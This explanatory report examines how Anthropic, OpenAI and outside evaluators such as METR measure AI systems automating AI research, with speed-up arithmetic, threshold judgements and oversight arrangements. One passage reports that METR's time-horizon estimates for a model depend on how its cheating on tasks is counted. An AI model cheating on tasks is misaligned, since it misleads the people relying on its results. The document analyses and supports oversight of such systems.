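Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The final version must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

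The result comes from timing the code and running automatic checks, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Anthropic had used similar tests as evidence about AI R&D-4 in the card for Opus 4.5. But Anthropic warns in a footnote that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and that it shouldn't be read as a real-world training speed-up. The comparison between models is more informative, though it can also make progress sound more dramatic than it is. If the original code took an hour to run, Opus 4's version would take 20 minutes, which saves 40 minutes. Mythos Preview's version, after a year of further progress, would take about 69 seconds, which saves another 19 minutes.

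As on MLE-bench, someone else has already decided what to improve. Anthropic has also tried to measure how well models make such decisions. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

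Those moments favour the models because Anthropic chose them for the researcher's mistakes. When it repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time. If research consisted of equal numbers of both kinds of moment, a model with those success rates would win

0.5 × 64% + 0.5 × 20% = 42%

of them. Skilled researchers presumably make more good moves than bad ones, so the figure for ordinary work is probably lower. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence that the models' judgement is improving.

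Anthropic also let a group of agents run a whole research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

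### How much of the work Claude leads

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure measures who does the work rather than how quickly it gets done, though Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* called it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

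The scale comes from Epoch AI, which listed over 60 AI research tasks and rated each from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 for how much current AI automates it. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the top three levels. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no human involvement, which would include finding the problem and putting the solution into use, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

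More than 90% of Anthropic's research and development was at level 3 or above in August, and none of the work it measured was at level 5.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic produced the ratings by first sampling about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. The company grouped the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI they used. A separate Claude model then assigned the automation level.

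A separate judge prevents the investigating model from grading its own report, but the two may miss the same things. If Claude tends to overlook the small corrections that people make during a task, both the investigator and the judge could mistake close direction for supervision. That error would move tasks from level 3 to level 4, and at least 64% of the work is at level 3 if the reported shares are right. A modest real improvement could also move many tasks past the threshold at once, so a jump from 1% to 26% doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful.

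The share could also rise because staff took on new work. Anthropic says that its employees use Claude for jobs that wouldn't otherwise have happened. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Suppose a team has 100 tasks, one of which Claude leads. If the team adds 34 clean-up jobs and gives them all to Claude, its share becomes

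(1 + 34) / (100 + 34) ≈ 26%

even though people do the other 99 tasks exactly as before. This assumes that every task counts equally. The example shows only how far such additions could move the figure, not how much of the real rise they explain.

Anthropic's other popular figure has a similar weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

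### Why progress need not have doubled

A model can reach Anthropic's current AI research threshold either by being able to replace the company's researchers or by helping to double the pace of progress. A 52-fold speed-up and a fourfold increase in output both sound like much more than a doubling. But they describe parts of the work, and the slowest parts limit the whole. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor of s, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

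1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose, unrealistically, that Claude made the 26% of work it leads go 52 times as fast and had no effect on anything else. The overall speed-up would be

1 / (0.74 + 0.26 / 52) ≈ 1.34

or about a third. Even if that work took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 1.35.

Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the employees' estimate may be a better starting point. If we accept their answer and set s to 4, overall progress would double only if the work that AI speeds up had taken up at least two-thirds of the time needed to develop a better model. If half of that time was spent waiting for training runs to finish, the overall speed-up would be 1.6. Anthropic has noticed such bottlenecks in its own work, where staff now produce code faster than people can review it and have more ideas than the company can pursue.

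The figures also have different baselines. The survey compared working with Mythos Preview to working with no AI, whereas the threshold compares the current rate of progress with an earlier one. Staff were already getting some help from AI in 2025, so part of their fourfold gain was presumably included in the earlier rate. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

All the figures can therefore be correct. Claude can be far faster than people at a narrow task, and lead a quarter of the work, without AI capabilities improving twice as fast.

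### How Anthropic judged its 2026 models

Anthropic found that none of four models it assessed between May and September crossed the threshold, but it did not need a full argument for each:

| Model | Anthropic's finding on AI research |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Does not advance the frontier beyond the most capable existing model |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June) | Below the threshold; weaker than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test |
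| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Below the threshold; comparable to Mythos 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | No sustained doubling of progress due to AI |

In the card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic used benchmark scores to compare the model with Mythos 5, not to measure how close it was to the threshold. This is an efficient way to clear a weaker model, and it works even if a benchmark measures research ability poorly, as long as it ranks the models correctly. But any mistake about Mythos 5 carries over to the models that Anthropic clears by comparison.

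Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 "is not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers" and did not meet the other part of the threshold, dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

The second condition requires a measure of progress. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index with a method called item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. In its standard form, a model of ability θ is expected to score

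1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

on a test of difficulty b, where a describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model that beats others on hard tests gets a higher θ, and developers can add harder tests as the old ones fill up. Progress doubles when θ rises twice as much per year as it did before.

Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's index, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organisation. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The two datasets overlap too little for readers to compare Anthropic's scores with Epoch's. Benchmarks therefore still inform the safety decision, but outsiders cannot recalculate the result.

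Even a clear doubling would meet the threshold only if Anthropic decided that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of it, since a larger training run or a new human idea could also speed up progress. This condition is reasonable because the threshold is about AI improving AI, but it could let the company explain away an inconvenient result.

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

METR reviewed an earlier version of this reasoning, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. On 8 May, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion" about automated research. METR thought Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample and the questions' wording and lack of detail, and cited its own earlier research showing that people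 struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

Employees could err in either direction. Someone who enjoys working with an agent may overestimate the time it saves, which would make the model look more dangerous. The same person might think of the few things it does badly when asked whether it could fully replace a junior colleague, and say no. Anthropic had relied on answers to this kind of question when it decided that Opus 4.5 was below AI R&D-4.

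METR's other main objection does not depend on the survey. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating it fully. Amdahl's law shows why this matters. If AI did 80% of the work ten times as fast and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go

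1 / (0.2 + 0.8 / 10) ≈ 3.6

times as fast, though the company would still need its researchers. The condition about doubled progress in Anthropic's current policy covers this case. It would not cover research that went 1.9 times as fast for several years, which could also leave safety work behind.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by that month. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

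Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and published the assessment. The complaint is fair, but OpenAI also published several results that make the achievement look less impressive.

The most quoted of OpenAI's measurements is that its research organisation gets 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so an agent that never stops completes three a day. The 3.1 is therefore roughly what OpenAI would record if each researcher kept one agent running around the clock. It doesn't measure whether the agent achieved as much as a person would have. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly treats the number as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands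 to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Use is also uneven. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure. The number of experiments per person was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company had also acquired much more computing power. Fewer staff were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions.

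The data on whether agents succeed are more useful. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task in real sessions would take a person and to judge whether the agent had completed it. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours. Those tasks are also shorter than the "few days" in OpenAI's definition.

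OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose agents clearly succeed at 50 tasks out of 100, clearly fail at 25, and have uncertain outcomes on the other 25. The published success rate would be 50 out of 75, or 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 75%. Leaving out uncertain outcomes is a sensible way to handle missing data, but it could exaggerate the trend if their share changed over time.

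### How the intern compares with the High threshold

OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is equivalent to giving every researcher the help of a very capable mid-career engineer. The name "intern" suggests that OpenAI's system falls short of this, since an intern ranks below a mid-career engineer. The system's definition makes this less clear, because engineers who assist researchers also carry out well-defined tasks under someone else's direction, and few interns can match a skilled researcher's speed on tasks that take a few days.

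OpenAI's data can support either answer. The median researcher uses agents every day, and OpenAI says its findings match many staff members' impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". But a manager would probably not call a mid-career engineer highly capable if more than half of that engineer's successful half-day tasks had needed correction. The threshold also concerns the benefit to every researcher, while a few very heavy users can raise the total running time.

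OpenAI's post did not say how the intern compares with the High threshold. It mentioned the Preparedness Framework only when discussing hacking, where there was early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level. It neither repeated nor withdrew OpenAI's judgement, made nine months earlier, that GPT-5.2-Codex was below High. GPT-5.5 came out between that judgement and the post. The self-improvement tests in its card included MLE-bench, but none measured how much faster OpenAI's staff work, which is what the threshold is about.

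A desire to avoid a High rating doesn't easily explain the silence, since the only specific requirement of that rating is tighter security. OpenAI also wasn't trying to make its progress look harmless. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about the dangers at the same time and called for companies to slow down. OpenAI wrote that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI.

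The post also reports that on 7 August, OpenAI limited Astra to more secure research environments because of the evidence about hacking. In the training work it analysed, the computing power it allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers had apparently switched to models that the new rules didn't cover. If safeguards for self-improvement worked the same way, crossing that threshold would slow a company down less than the rules imply.

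### What outsiders found when they tested the models

Outsiders can't recalculate the companies' internal figures, but they can test the same models on their own long tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating.

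The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest, a larger ratio than any scaffold change produced on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic says time horizons have been doubling about every four months. At that rate, going from 11.3 hours to 270 would take about a year and a half. Neither extreme is obviously the right one to use for a safety decision. A model that cheats has not shown it can do the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly. A company that wanted an automated researcher would also have to check the work of one that cheats.

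Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked people who knew the research to judge it. They had agents work on the questions behind two research projects and showed the results to the projects' original authors, who rejected both. Two failures are too few to estimate a success rate. By the calculation used earlier for o3-mini's zero, they are compatible with a true rate as high as

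1 − 0.05^(1/2) ≈ 78%

Authors may also be hard to satisfy when an agent approaches their question differently. Even so, the result fits Anthropic's own account that Claude is better at carrying out experiments than at choosing which ones are worth doing. It also resembles METR's finding that maintainers rejected many bug fixes that had passed the automatic tests.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

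*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that the evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic has since begun to give a team from METR access like that of its own employees, as it announced on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*.

Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish their assessments without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions to protect information such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six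 METR researchers employee-level access*.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture.

The METR team could check much of what readers have to take on trust. They could rate a sample of the 15,000 tasks by hand and see how often their ratings match Claude's, or find out which benchmarks Anthropic used to decide that progress hadn't doubled. METR has a record of publicly disagreeing with Anthropic.

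Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in comments collected by Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams of inspectors, who follow procedures established over decades. The amount of work at Anthropic supports his objection. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. Its monitoring software flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passed about 50 to people. But six people don't need to read every transcript to find out whether a published figure is sound, and METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's survey from outside the company.

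In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed making such access a legal requirement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds its own successors without people. To enforce a speed limit, regulators would need to measure how close a company was to it. At present a company can announce that its model leads 26% of its research, and the figure by itself triggers no safeguard. A legal limit would give the company a reason to stay just below it, which it could probably do by asking for a slightly stricter definition of "leads".
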